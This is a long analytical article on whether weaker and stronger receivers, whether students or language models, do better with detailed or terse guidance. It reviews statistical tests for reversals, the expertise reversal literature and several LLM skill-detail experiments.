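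Comparing more receivers makes an apparent reversal more likely to arise by chance, so the threshold for accepting one as real rises. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) reproduces an example from Gail and Simon in which the share of patients free of disease after three years differed between two treatments by +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points in four groups. The one positive difference is 2.07 standard errors from zero, enough to be significant by itself, but Held's formula gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the reversal.

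An interaction can be statistically significant without establishing a reversal. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a trial in which surgeons repairing burst blood vessels in the brain cooled some patients during the operation. Among men, 69 percent of those cooled had a good outcome, against 57 percent of the others. Among women, the figures were 64 and 66 percent. The interaction between treatment and sex was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test for a reversal gave a p-value above 0.2, because the women's 2-point difference could easily be chance.

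That result did not rule out a reversal either. In their Bayesian analysis, Bayman and colleagues began with a 16 percent probability that cooling was better for one sex and worse for the other, and the data raised it to 64 percent. But the probability of a reversal large enough to matter medically, which they set at about 10 points in each direction, was effectively zero. Someone testing guidance might similarly find that a reversal is probable but too small to justify maintaining two versions.

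The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals. Boos and colleagues consider a ten-hospital trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the treatment's average effect. If the treatment harms patients in two hospitals as much as it helps the average patient, the test has at most a 35 percent chance of detecting the reversal. If two of ten models do better with a different text from the other eight, a test on those models could miss the reversal for the same reason.

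Some researchers instead test each group separately and look for an effect that is significant in one but not the other. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* (1994) warns that this pattern doesn't show that a treatment works differently in the two groups, since the second may have too few patients to detect the effect. Likewise, a detailed skill that significantly helps a weak receiver but has no significant effect on a strong one may help both equally.

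### Real differences with other causes

More trials can't correct a comparison distorted by something other than the guidance, such as a ceiling on scores. If a strong receiver scores 98 out of 100 with the terse skill, the detailed skill can add at most 2 points, however useful its steps would be on harder tasks. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that tests near a ceiling or at chance level have too little power to show that a factor has no effect. The same problem occurs at the floor, when a weak receiver fails almost every task with either skill.

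A tester can avoid floor and ceiling effects by choosing tasks that the weak model sometimes solves and the strong one sometimes fails. The runs used to choose the tasks should be separate from those used to compare the guidance texts. A model that failed a task through bad luck will tend to do better next time, and the tester could mistake this improvement for an effect of the guidance.

Comparing models from different families or generations makes it hard to attribute a reversal to capability. A small model from one company and a large one from another also differ in their training data and in how their developers taught them to follow instructions. A newer model's training data may also include the test tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats model family as a separate source of variation, alongside prompts,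 groups of related questions and repeated runs. Models of different sizes from one family are easier to compare, though their developer may still have trained them differently.

The texts can also differ in more than detail. A model asked to expand a terse skill may correct a mistake, add a useful fact or leave out a warning. If the strong receiver then does worse with the longer version, the missing warning could be the cause. The tester can list every recommendation and exception in the terse version and check that the detailed version has the same ones. A third version, with the terse text padded to the length of the detailed one with irrelevant material, would help separate the effect of the added steps from the effect of length.

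Two texts that give the same advice still differ in wording, and one wording may happen to suit a particular model. A single pair can show a reversal between those two texts, but a claim about detail in general needs several wordings at each level of detail. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied tests in which one model marks text and found that standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small when they ignored the choice of marking model and the wording of its prompt. If a model marks the receiver's answers, the tester should therefore also check that the result holds with other marking models.

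### A design that could settle the question

The tester would first write several pairs of guidance texts and make no further edits once they were written. Each pair would give the same advice at two levels of detail, with more than one wording at each level. The tester would then give the texts to four or five models from one family, running in the same harness, with unassisted scores spread over a wide range. Testing a second family would show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Every model would attempt every task several times with every text, on tasks that nobody had used to write or select the guidance.

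The tester can check this procedure by giving the receivers the same text under two labels. Any reversal between the labels is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

Since every receiver attempts every combination, the tester can estimate how much of the variation comes from the receiver, the text, the task and the pairing of receiver with text. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) fits this kind of model to errors in language models' assessments of classroom transcripts. A large contribution from the pairing shows that receivers respond differently to the texts, but the texts may still rank in the same order for every receiver, so the tester also needs the sign of D for each receiver.

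The report should give D for each receiver and the interaction between receivers, all with confidence intervals. In the invented table, the interaction is 7 − (−6) = 13 points. With 140 independent trials per condition, its 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 28 points, so the data would be consistent with either no interaction or a very large one.

Failing to find a reversal is not enough to show that one ranking holds for every receiver. The tester has to decide beforehand how large a reversal must be to matter. If that margin is 2 points, the interval for D must lie above −2 for every receiver, or below +2 for every receiver. Without pairing or averaging, narrowing an interval to ±2 points takes about 4,800 trials per condition when success is near 50 percent.

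## What research on human learners found

The oldest evidence about crossovers comes from education, where the receiver is a student and the artefact is a lesson. In his 1957 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Lee Cronbach called for research on *aptitude–treatment interactions*. Snow (1976), in *Research on Aptitudes*, defines an aptitude as any characteristic that predicts a person's chance of success under a given treatment, so anxiety and existing knowledge count as well as intelligence. An aptitude interacts with the treatment when it predicts success differently under different teaching methods.

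Cronbach pointed out that a good predictor of success can be useless for choosing a teaching method. A general intelligence test predicts marks in most subjects, but if every student learns more from one curriculum than from another, the test score is no reason to put anyone in the worse one. Likewise, a model's unassisted score may predict its assisted score very well without indicating which skill suits the model.

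Researchers did find some crossovers. In an experiment by Domino that Snow describes, one instructor taught four sections of introductory psychology, two in a structured style that rewarded conformity and two in a style that rewarded independence. Domino chose students with opposite scores on two personality scales and divided them randomly between the styles. Students who achieved through independence did best in the sections that rewarded it, and those who achieved through conformity did best in the structured ones. Dowaliby and Schumer found that anxious students at a junior college learned more when the teacher did most of the talking, while calmer students learned more when the class took part. Domino later got the same result in an English course.

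Peterson tested the four combinations of high or low structure and high or low participation on four high-school classes, 94 students in all. The results roughly matched Domino's but complicated Dowaliby and Schumer's. Because each combination was tried on only one class, anything peculiar to that class could be mistaken for an effect of the method. After reviewing the whole field, Cronbach and Snow concluded that interactions certainly exist, but that few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

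Cronbach (1975), in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, reported that research on interactions was flourishing, but he no longer thought his 1957 programme sufficient. Interactions can involve more than two factors. If the best method depends on a student's anxiety, that dependence may itself vary with the student's ability, the subject and the teacher. With just two levels each, those four factors make 16 combinations, and a researcher would need enough students in every one to compare the methods. Shavelson (2009), in *Lee J. Cronbach*, a memoir by a former colleague, adds that Cronbach came to believe that "facts decay" as society changes, so a reversal found in one generation of students might not hold for the next. Findings about models may go out of date sooner, because developers replace models far more often than one generation of students follows another.

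### The expertise reversal effect

One interaction that has held up better than most is between guidance and how much a student already knows about the subject. Novices tend to learn more from *worked examples*, which show every step of a solution, than from solving problems themselves. Students who know more tend to learn better with less guidance. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named this the *expertise reversal effect*. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) uses "expert" for anyone fluent in a narrow class of tasks, so a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. The experts in these studies are rarely professionals.

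Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, looked for the effect among 185 students in introductory engineering courses at Arizona State University. A week before a computer lesson on the resistance of electrical circuits, the students took a 12-point test on electricity. The researchers classed the 93 who scored 7 or more as high-knowledge (average 9.8) and the other 92 as low-knowledge (average 4.5). They randomly assigned the students in each group to one of three versions of the lesson.

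In the example-first version, students studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem. The problem-first version reversed that order. In the fading version, the first example was complete, the second left its last step for the student, the third left two steps, and the last was an ordinary problem. All three versions covered the same content in eight items and left 12 steps for the student to solve, so they differed only in when students saw the worked steps.

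The students then took a written test. Four *near-transfer* problems had the same structure as the lesson's problems, with new stories and numbers. Four *far-transfer* problems required students to apply the same physical laws in a different order, for example to find a battery's voltage instead of a circuit's resistance. Each set was worth 12 points.

| Test | Prior knowledge | Example first | Problem first | Fading |
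|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer | Low | 11.52 | 10.76 | 10.93 |
| Near transfer | High | 11.25 | 11.84 | 11.67 |
| Far transfer | Low | 5.64 | 5.10 | 3.70 |
| Far transfer | High | 9.21 | 8.63 | 7.97 |

On near transfer, low-knowledge students scored 0.76 points higher when the example came first than when the problem did, and high-knowledge students scored 0.59 points lower. The interaction between prior knowledge and version was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a reversal. Reisslein and colleagues did not test the difference between these two versions within each group. Based on their published averages and standard deviations, the low-knowledge difference is 1.62 standard errors above zero and the high-knowledge difference is 1.87 below. The Gail–Simon test requires 1.645 in both directions, so the reversal narrowly misses significance (p ≈ 0.053). The near-transfer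 test was also too easy to measure the high-knowledge students well. Those who began with a problem averaged 11.84 out of 12, which left almost no room for a larger advantage.

The crossover did not appear on the far-transfer problems, which were much harder. Both groups did best with the example first and worst with fading, although the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance. If the near-transfer crossover is real, it may apply only to problems that closely resemble the lesson.

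### Pooling the experiments

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gives much stronger evidence than any one experiment. It combined 176 effect sizes from 60 experiments with 5,924 participants, according to Malamed's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that, on average, students with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428.

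The effect of high support reverses for experts, which makes it a crossover. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support outscores about 69 percent of novices with low support, while the average expert with low support outscores about 67 percent of experts with high support.

Supporting novices helps them slightly more than withholding support helps experts. A teacher who had to use one lesson for a class split evenly between the two groups would do better with the supportive version, but only by about 0.04 standard deviations on average. The experts in that class would do 0.428 standard deviations worse than they would with less support.

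The effect is well supported, but it also depends on the students' level of education and on the subject. It was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies took place in primary schools. Cronbach had warned that interactions like this one vary with other factors.

The reversal across 60 experiments is an average, and individual lessons may not show it. Researchers sometimes use the term "expertise reversal" even when experts merely stop benefiting from guidance. Reisslein and colleagues cite a study of trade apprentices learning to program relay circuits, in which worked examples were better at first, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a similar result among university students keeping learning journals.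 Written prompts helped them early in the semester but made no difference to what they learned later. The same article notes that a full reversal is less likely when novices and experts are close in expertise, and that experts usually outscore novices whichever method they get.

### Why detail might hurt an expert

Kalyuga's explanation starts from working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about and can manage only a few unfamiliar items at a time. Knowledge in long-term memory eases this limit by letting a person treat several items as one. For example, someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can easily work out 25 × 25 × 4. A novice without such knowledge has to search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves little capacity for learning, but a worked example makes the search unnecessary.

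Experts who already know a procedure don't need an example of it, but they still read the example and compare it with what they know, and the comparison takes up working memory. If the example uses a different method from their own, reconciling the two takes further effort.

A study of Shakespeare readers by Oksa and colleagues, described by the Chartered College of Teaching, fits this account. Novices learned more when extracts had a modern translation and explanations between the lines, but Shakespeare experts did better without these notes. Experts who had the notes reported a higher mental load and could not stop themselves checking the notes against their own interpretations. An ideal reader, as Blackwell's theorem assumes, would have ignored them without effort.

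The theory is hard to refute because the same material can count as useful for one person and wasteful for another. A researcher who sees experts do worse with an explanation can always conclude that it was redundant for them. Separate ratings of mental load, like those in the Shakespeare study, make the theory easier to test. Motivation could also explain why experts do worse with guidance. The experienced journal writers put in less effort with prompts than without them, and Learning and the Brain suggests that too much support makes experts feel less in control of their work.

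In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara and colleagues (1996) gave school students versions of a science text that varied in how explicitly they connected one idea to the next. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the coherent text, while those who knew more did better with the least coherent one. The knowledgeable students' advantage appeared on tasks that required inference and problem solving, but not on simple recall. McNamara and colleagues argue that gaps in a text force knowledgeable readers to work out the missing connections, and that this extra effort gives them a deeper understanding. Kalyuga, in contrast, argues that experts benefit from a sparser text because it takes less effort.

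### Learning styles

Many teachers have believed in another crossover, in which "visual" learners do best with pictures and "verbal" learners do best with words. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) argued that to support this belief, researchers would have to sort students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. The best method for one style would then have to differ from the best method for another, so it would not be enough for the same method to help one style more. The review found few studies with a suitable design and almost no evidence of such a crossover.

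Students may prefer one format without learning more from it. Similarly, a model's stated preference between two skills would be weak evidence about which one improves its score.

Learning and the Brain calls the theory of learning styles thoroughly debunked. Pashler and colleagues concluded more narrowly that schools had no good reason to use it, and allowed that some untested version might be right.

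Expertise reversal means that the best teaching method changes in an orderly way as a student's knowledge grows. The theory of learning styles implies that students at the same level need different methods because they are different kinds of learner. The human evidence is much better for an orderly change with knowledge. However, this is only weak evidence against model-specific rankings of guidance, because models from different companies may differ in ways that students in the same school do not.

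### From students to language models

Some AI researchers have compared their own results to expertise reversal. Redundancy carries over most easily, since a strong model, like an expert, may already know what a detailed skill explains. The Shakespeare study suggests that it also matters whether the model can ignore the explanation. A tester could check this by adding correct but unnecessary steps to a skill and seeing whether the strong model's score falls.

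Most human experiments, though, including the one by Reisslein and colleagues, test students after the lesson, whereas a model can usually read the skill while it works. With people, the timing of the test can change which method looks better. *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term performance* compared worked examples with practice problems among 166 Dutch fifth-grade pupils. Five minutes after the lesson, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Among pupils tested after a week, those who had solved problems did better.

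A model with fixed weights has no equivalent of that week, because working out a skill's missing steps today doesn't make it better at the task tomorrow unless its harness saves the result. McNamara's explanation therefore applies poorly to instructions in a prompt, although a terse prompt might still lead a model to reason more carefully within a single run. It applies better to training examples, which change the model.

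A model's context also differs from human working memory. A person can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, but a context can hold whole books, and the model can consult the exact wording of any passage as it writes. A list of 20 steps that would overwhelm a person takes up very little of the context. Additional text may still distract a model, but the limits psychologists have measured in people can't be used to predict by how much.

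The novices and experts in these experiments differed mainly in what they knew. Reisslein's low-knowledge students could evidently follow the guidance, since they solved the lesson's practice steps about as accurately as the high-knowledge students (10.7 against 10.9 out of 12). A weak model may also have trouble following long instructions, which could produce the opposite of the pattern seen in students.

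## Experiments that change only the level of detail

The most direct test of whether strong models need less detail than weak ones is to give models of different strengths the same advice, each at several levels of detail. Yu and colleagues did this in a preliminary study for a system that rewrites skills to suit each model.

### Household tasks with three versions of one skill library

The study used ALFWorld, a simulated house that an agent explores by typing commands such as "go to countertop 1" and reading the result. The simplest of its six types of task is to find an object and put it somewhere, while others also require the agent to clean, heat or cool the object. At each step, a search program picks the most relevant skills from a library and adds them to the agent's input.

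The moderate version of the library already existed. Yu and colleagues rewrote it into a concise and a detailed version that were meant to preserve its principles. One principle tells the agent how to search a room. Paraphrased, the three versions are:

> Concise: Look in every place once before going back to any of them.
>
> Moderate: Look once in every likely place before going back to any, starting with those you haven't seen or opened. Do this whenever the object is still missing and there are places left to check.
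>
> Detailed: List every place in the room. Go to each in turn with the "go to" command, and use the "open" command on anything closed. Read the result for the object's exact name. Never go back to a place you have checked. Decide that the object is absent only when you have checked everywhere. Always begin this way when a task involves finding something.

The original detailed version also walks through a search for a mug. It runs to about 180 words, against 8 for the concise one.

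The receivers were four Qwen3 models from Alibaba and three Gemma3 models from Google. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
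| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

The three largest models did best with detailed skills. Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B did best with concise skills, Qwen3-4B with moderate ones, and Qwen3-8B with none. These results go against the common advice to give strong models less detail, and against the expertise reversal effect in students.

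### Testing the differences

Different winners are weak evidence by themselves, because noise alone would usually produce them. Testing the differences requires knowing the number of episodes (attempts at a task) behind each rate. Yu and colleagues don't state this number, but the percentages imply it. For example, Qwen3-14B's 36.8 percent with concise skills matches 103 successes in 280 episodes, but no whole number of successes in 140. The Qwen3 rates for concise and detailed skills all fit 280 episodes, probably two runs through 140 tasks, and the other rates fit 140.

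Judging by the rates for each task type, the Qwen3 models faced a slightly different mix of tasks with concise and detailed skills than with moderate skills or none. Reweighting the results to a common mix changes each overall rate by less than a point, but the fairest comparison is still between concise and detailed skills, which were tested on the same mix. The next table orders the models by their unassisted scores. Its last column is calculated as if every episode were independent.

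| Model | Score alone | Detailed minus concise | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | −12.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | −3.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | +7.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | −10.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | +2.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | +10.7 | 2.6 |

Among the four Qwen3 models, the Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for a reversal. That figure treats the 280 episodes as independent, but they come from two runs through the same tasks. In the worst case, where the second run repeats the first exactly, the p-value rises to about 0.13. Comparing the concise and detailed skills task by task could lower it. The Gemma3 models alone give about 0.19, since Gemma3-27B's better results with the detailed skill could easily be chance. All seven models together give about 0.04 if the episodes are independent.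 A real reversal between concise and detailed skills is therefore likely, but this study doesn't establish it.

The evidence is much clearer that detailed skills harmed two of the smaller models. Gemma3-4B completed 15 of 140 tasks without skills and 0 with detailed skills. Qwen3-8B scored 15 points lower with detailed skills than without skills, a gap of 3.3 standard errors. Its smaller losses with concise and moderate skills could be due to chance.

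The finer distinctions between models are much less certain. Qwen3-4B did best with moderate skills, but by only four successes in 140 over no skill. Gemma3-12B did best with concise skills, by a single success over detailed ones. Qwen3-32B's scores with the three versions are within 2.2 points of each other. Yu and colleagues also argue that models of the same size from different families need different skills, because Qwen3-4B did best with moderate skills and Gemma3-4B with concise ones. The evidence for this is weak, because each model's difference between those two versions is smaller than one standard error, and the test for a reversal gives a p-value of about 0.19.

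### Where the detail helped

The results by task type may explain why detail helped some models and harmed others. Each cell below gives the success rate first with concise skills and then with detailed ones.

| Model | Put an object somewhere | Clean it first | Cool it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.2 → 6.5 | 33.9 → 17.9 | 11.3 → 13.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.2 → 64.5 | 26.8 → 46.4 | 13.7 → 34.1 |
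| Qwen3-32B | 56.5 → 54.8 | 41.0 → 46.4 | 18.2 → 36.4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.3 → 41.9 | 21.4 → 60.7 | 9.1 → 31.8 |

The three largest models all did worse with detailed skills on the simplest tasks and better on those that involved cleaning or cooling. Each of these columns covers only 22 to 31 different tasks, so any one figure is unreliable, but the pattern is the same in all three models. Detail didn't help any of them on the 16 heating tasks. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-27B scored the same with both versions, and Qwen3-32B scored 6 points lower with the detailed one. The larger models' overall gain from detail therefore seems to depend on the mix of tasks. On the simplest tasks alone, six of the seven models, all except Gemma3-12B, did better with concise skills.

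The detailed skills may have helped with cleaning and cooling because they give the exact sequence of commands, but giving the sequence didn't help with heating. In the concise heating skill, one short sentence covers opening the microwave, putting the object in and heating it. The detailed one lists six commands in order and includes warnings about two common mistakes. The three largest models did no better with the detailed skill, and the four smaller ones did worse, perhaps because they had trouble keeping track of the commands.

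On simple tasks, the instructions seem to have replaced a better method. Yu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B's runs, the model often solved tasks in a few direct actions without skills, but explored or deliberated too much with them. Its success rate on the simplest tasks was 54.3 percent without skills and 6.5 percent with detailed skills. In theory, this can happen to any receiver that already has a good method, and here it was worst in one of the smaller models.

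The experiment changed more than the level of detail. The concise search principle doesn't mention the commands for moving and opening things, so the detailed version may have given the agent new information. The detailed version is also about 20 times as long, and the experiment had no padded version of the concise text, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the steps. Each level of detail was tested with only one wording. The Qwen3 models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the detailed steps may have replaced planning that the models would otherwise have written out.

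### Long and short skills in SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of results. It tests agents on professional tasks such as analysing financial filings or scheduling a factory. Each task comes with skills that contributors wrote and reviewers checked, and a program that marks the result. The current version has 87 tasks and 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. On average, the skills raised the success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

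Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their skills. The average gain was 19.0 points for the shortest quarter of tasks, 21.5 for the next quarter, 14.5 for the 38 tasks with longer skills, and 0.7 for the five with the longest. They conclude that focused documentation works better than comprehensive documentation.

This comparison is between different tasks, each with its own skills, so it can't show what would happen if someone shortened a long skill. The tasks with the longest skills may be ones where guidance helps little. That group also has only five tasks. On a flood-risk task, the skill named the statistical method that US government hydrologists use and the exact functions for applying it, and success rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent. One task like that among the five would have raised the group's average gain by about 13 points.

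An earlier version of SkillsBench, with 84 tasks and seven configurations, also found that the longest skills did worst, with a loss of 2.9 points. But the second-longest group had the largest gain in that version, and only the third-largest in the current one.

The results by length are averages over all 18 configurations, with no breakdown by model. They could look the same whether every model did badly with the longest skills or strong models did very badly and weak models did well, so they are not evidence for or against a crossover.

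Li and colleagues also examined tasks on which skills lowered the average score. In some, the skill led agents to use an elaborate optimisation method when a simpler one would have worked. In others, agents followed a generic recipe instead of a better approach they would have taken unaided. These failures resemble Qwen3-8B's in the simulated house, and the models tested here included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The losses were modest, though, at 7.4 points or less on the tasks the paper lists.

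### A controlled test with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, compared different versions of the same skills on 30 SkillsBench tasks. They listed the essential content of each skill and wrote four new versions from that list. The first stated general principles and decision rules. The second gave a procedure with decision points and common pitfalls, and the third added one short worked example to that procedure. The fourth and most detailed was a checklist of operations and recovery steps. Audits checked that each version kept the essential content and added nothing unsupported.

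They tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with these versions, with the original skills, and with no skill. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, for 1,800 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Original | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| Principles | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Procedure | 61.3 | 44.0 |
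| Procedure with example | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| Checklist | 58.7 | 45.3 |

Having a skill in any form raised the score by 18 to 36 points, and the form mattered far less. GPT-5.5 scored 0.7 points higher with the checklist than with the principles (95 percent interval −10.0 to +12.0), while DeepSeek scored 6.7 points lower (−14.7 to +0.7). Adding an example to the procedure raised the score by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 (−5.3 to +6.0) and 1.3 points for DeepSeek (−6.0 to +9.3).

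Xu and Wu conclude that the effects of presentation were small, uncertain and dependent on the model. The evidence that they depend on the model is weak. The difference between the checklist and the principles has opposite signs for the two models, but for GPT-5.5 it is only about a tenth of a standard error from zero. The opposite signs also depend on the main analysis's rule that a run passes only if it earns full marks. When partial marks count, both models score lower with the checklist than with the principles, by 1.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for DeepSeek.

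The study can't rule out a sizeable crossover either. Xu and Wu estimate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting differences of 8 to 16 points, depending on the comparison, so they could easily have missed a reversal of 5 points in each direction. The two models were also a poor choice for testing an effect of capability, since their scores without skills were only 5.3 points apart, and they came from different companies and ran with different reasoning settings. Xu and Wu suggest that the checklist may have interfered with DeepSeek's own planning, because that model ran with a high reasoning setting, but they didn't test this.

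A second study, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026), compared GPT-5.5 with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 40 SkillsBench tasks. A language model condensed each skill into short instructions under headings, which cut the average length from 4,550 tokens to 2,981. GPT-5.5 scored 64.2 percent with the original skills and 55.8 percent with the condensed ones, although it should have improved if strong models do better with less text. The smaller model fell further, from 42.5 to 29.2 percent. When the smaller model did the condensing instead, GPT-5.5 lost about 14 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 10. None of these losses is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

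The condensed skills may have scored lower because they left out useful content. On GPT-5.4 mini, Xu and Wu also tried a program that shortened the skills only by deleting whole sentences. It removed about a fifth of the text, and the model scored 44.2 percent, slightly above its score with the originals. The interval for that difference runs from −7.5 to +9.2 points. They didn't test this version on GPT-5.5, so the study doesn't compare the two models on shortening without rewriting.

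### Vague and specific questions

Other studies change the level of detail in the question itself, which is a less direct test. In *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025), GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning problems in detailed form and then rewrote each one twice, removing guidance and constraints. The detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vague ones 57.

GPT-4 answered 60 percent of the vague questions correctly, 70 percent of the moderate ones and 83 percent of the detailed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34, 51 and 68 percent. Both models did best with the most detail, so there is no crossover. They also did best with the most detail when Kim asked them to reason step by step, plan first, or take a majority vote over several answers.

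Which model benefits more from detail depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. The weaker model, o3-mini, gained 34 points and GPT-4 gained 23, which fits Kim's conclusion that the weaker model depends more on detail. But GPT-4 started closer to a perfect score and removed 58 percent of its errors, compared with 52 percent for o3-mini. GPT-4 also removed the larger share under the other three methods.

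Even the unequal gain is uncertain, for several reasons. A vague question may lack a fact or constraint needed to reach the expected answer, and even a stronger model can't supply it. Nobody checked the questions and answers by hand, GPT-3.5 marked the responses, and Kim reports no confidence intervals. Surprisingly, o3-mini was the weaker receiver, although OpenAI built it for reasoning and released it almost two years after GPT-4.

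Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, ran a larger test of this kind on programming problems. They gave GPT-4.1 each problem with its solution and had it write a very detailed description. They then made less detailed versions by summarising the description, keeping only some of its paragraphs, or cutting out blocks of sentences. Eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters received the descriptions.

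More detail generally helped models of every size. On problems that require parallel code, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 48 percent with no description, 80 percent with a 200-word summary and 97 percent with the full description. On HumanEval, a set of easier problems, it did slightly better with the 200-word summary (92 percent) than with the full description (86 percent). The other models showed a similar small decline, so this isn't evidence of a crossover either.

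The versions that only drop paragraphs or sentences contain nothing that the full description lacks, so an ideal reader would never do better with them. The models came close to this. But GPT-4.1 had seen the solutions when it wrote the descriptions, so the longer ones also contained more of the answer. Zi and colleagues also edited or regenerated 25 of the full descriptions until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could usually solve the problems, which biases the results towards detail for that model in particular.

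*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that more specific instructions did not consistently help models that write code. One pattern did fit the common advice. When specialised coding models wrote Java, the larger ones more often did best with no worked examples, and adding examples could lower their scores. But adding examples isn't the same as spelling out steps, and in Xu and Wu's controlled test, one worked example made almost no difference to either model.

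### The direction of the evidence

None of the tests that rewrote the same skills supported the common advice that weak models do better with detailed skills and strong models with terse ones. The only evidence that weak and strong models do better with different versions comes from the simulated house, where the pattern was reversed. All four models with 12 billion parameters or fewer scored higher with concise skills, and all three with 14 billion or more scored higher with detailed ones. If size were irrelevant, the three models that did better with detail would be the three largest only 1 time in 35.

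The pattern holds slightly less well when the models are ordered by their unassisted scores. Gemma3-27B scored 21.4 percent alone and did better with detailed skills, while Qwen3-8B scored 32.1 percent alone and did better with concise ones. Size may therefore predict better than unassisted score whether a model can use a long text. But the difference between Gemma3-27B's scores with detailed and concise skills is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so this exception could be chance.

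Even the strongest receivers in that experiment were weak by current standards, since none of them completed half the tasks. *EfficientSkill* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, the kind of model people have in mind when they advise keeping instructions short for strong models, completes 88.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks with one set of learned skills and 93.2 percent with a pruned set. But the pruned skills differ in content as well as length, and pruning raised the average score across four models of different strengths, so the result doesn't show that only strong models benefit from shorter skills.

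The simulated-house results and the common advice could both be right. The weakest models may be unable to follow detailed skills, while somewhat stronger ones can follow them and still need the information. The strongest may already have that information. In that case, the best level of detail would rise with capability and then fall, and a developer who tested only a weak and a mid-level model would draw the wrong conclusion about a strong one. Testing this would require models from one family that complete between 10 and 90 percent of the same tasks without help.

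## The same prompt given to weaker and stronger models

Rewriting a skill at a new level of detail can accidentally change its content. This is less of a risk with short prompts, because a tester can give the same few sentences to several models and check their answers against known solutions.

### Rules that stopped helping

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems told as short stories. The first was the bare question. The second also asked the model to think step by step, give its reasoning and then state the answer. The third set rules for the reasoning. Paraphrased, it reads:

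> Act purely as a mathematical reasoning engine.
>
> 1. Use only numbers and relationships that the problem states.
> 2. Don't use common sense or world knowledge.
> 3. Work in steps and show all the arithmetic.
> 4. Put the result after the words "Final Answer".

Khan wrote the rules after studying the errors of less capable models, which often added their own assumptions to a problem. Three OpenAI models received the rules, and the table shows the percentage of problems each solved.

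| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

The two weaker models did best with the rules, while gpt-5 did best with the plain request to think step by step. Khan calls this a "prompting inversion", in which rules that help weaker models constrain a stronger one. But gpt-5 solved as many problems with the rules as with the bare question, so there was no negative transfer. If the reversal is real, it occurred because the step-by-step request helped gpt-5 while the rules made no difference.

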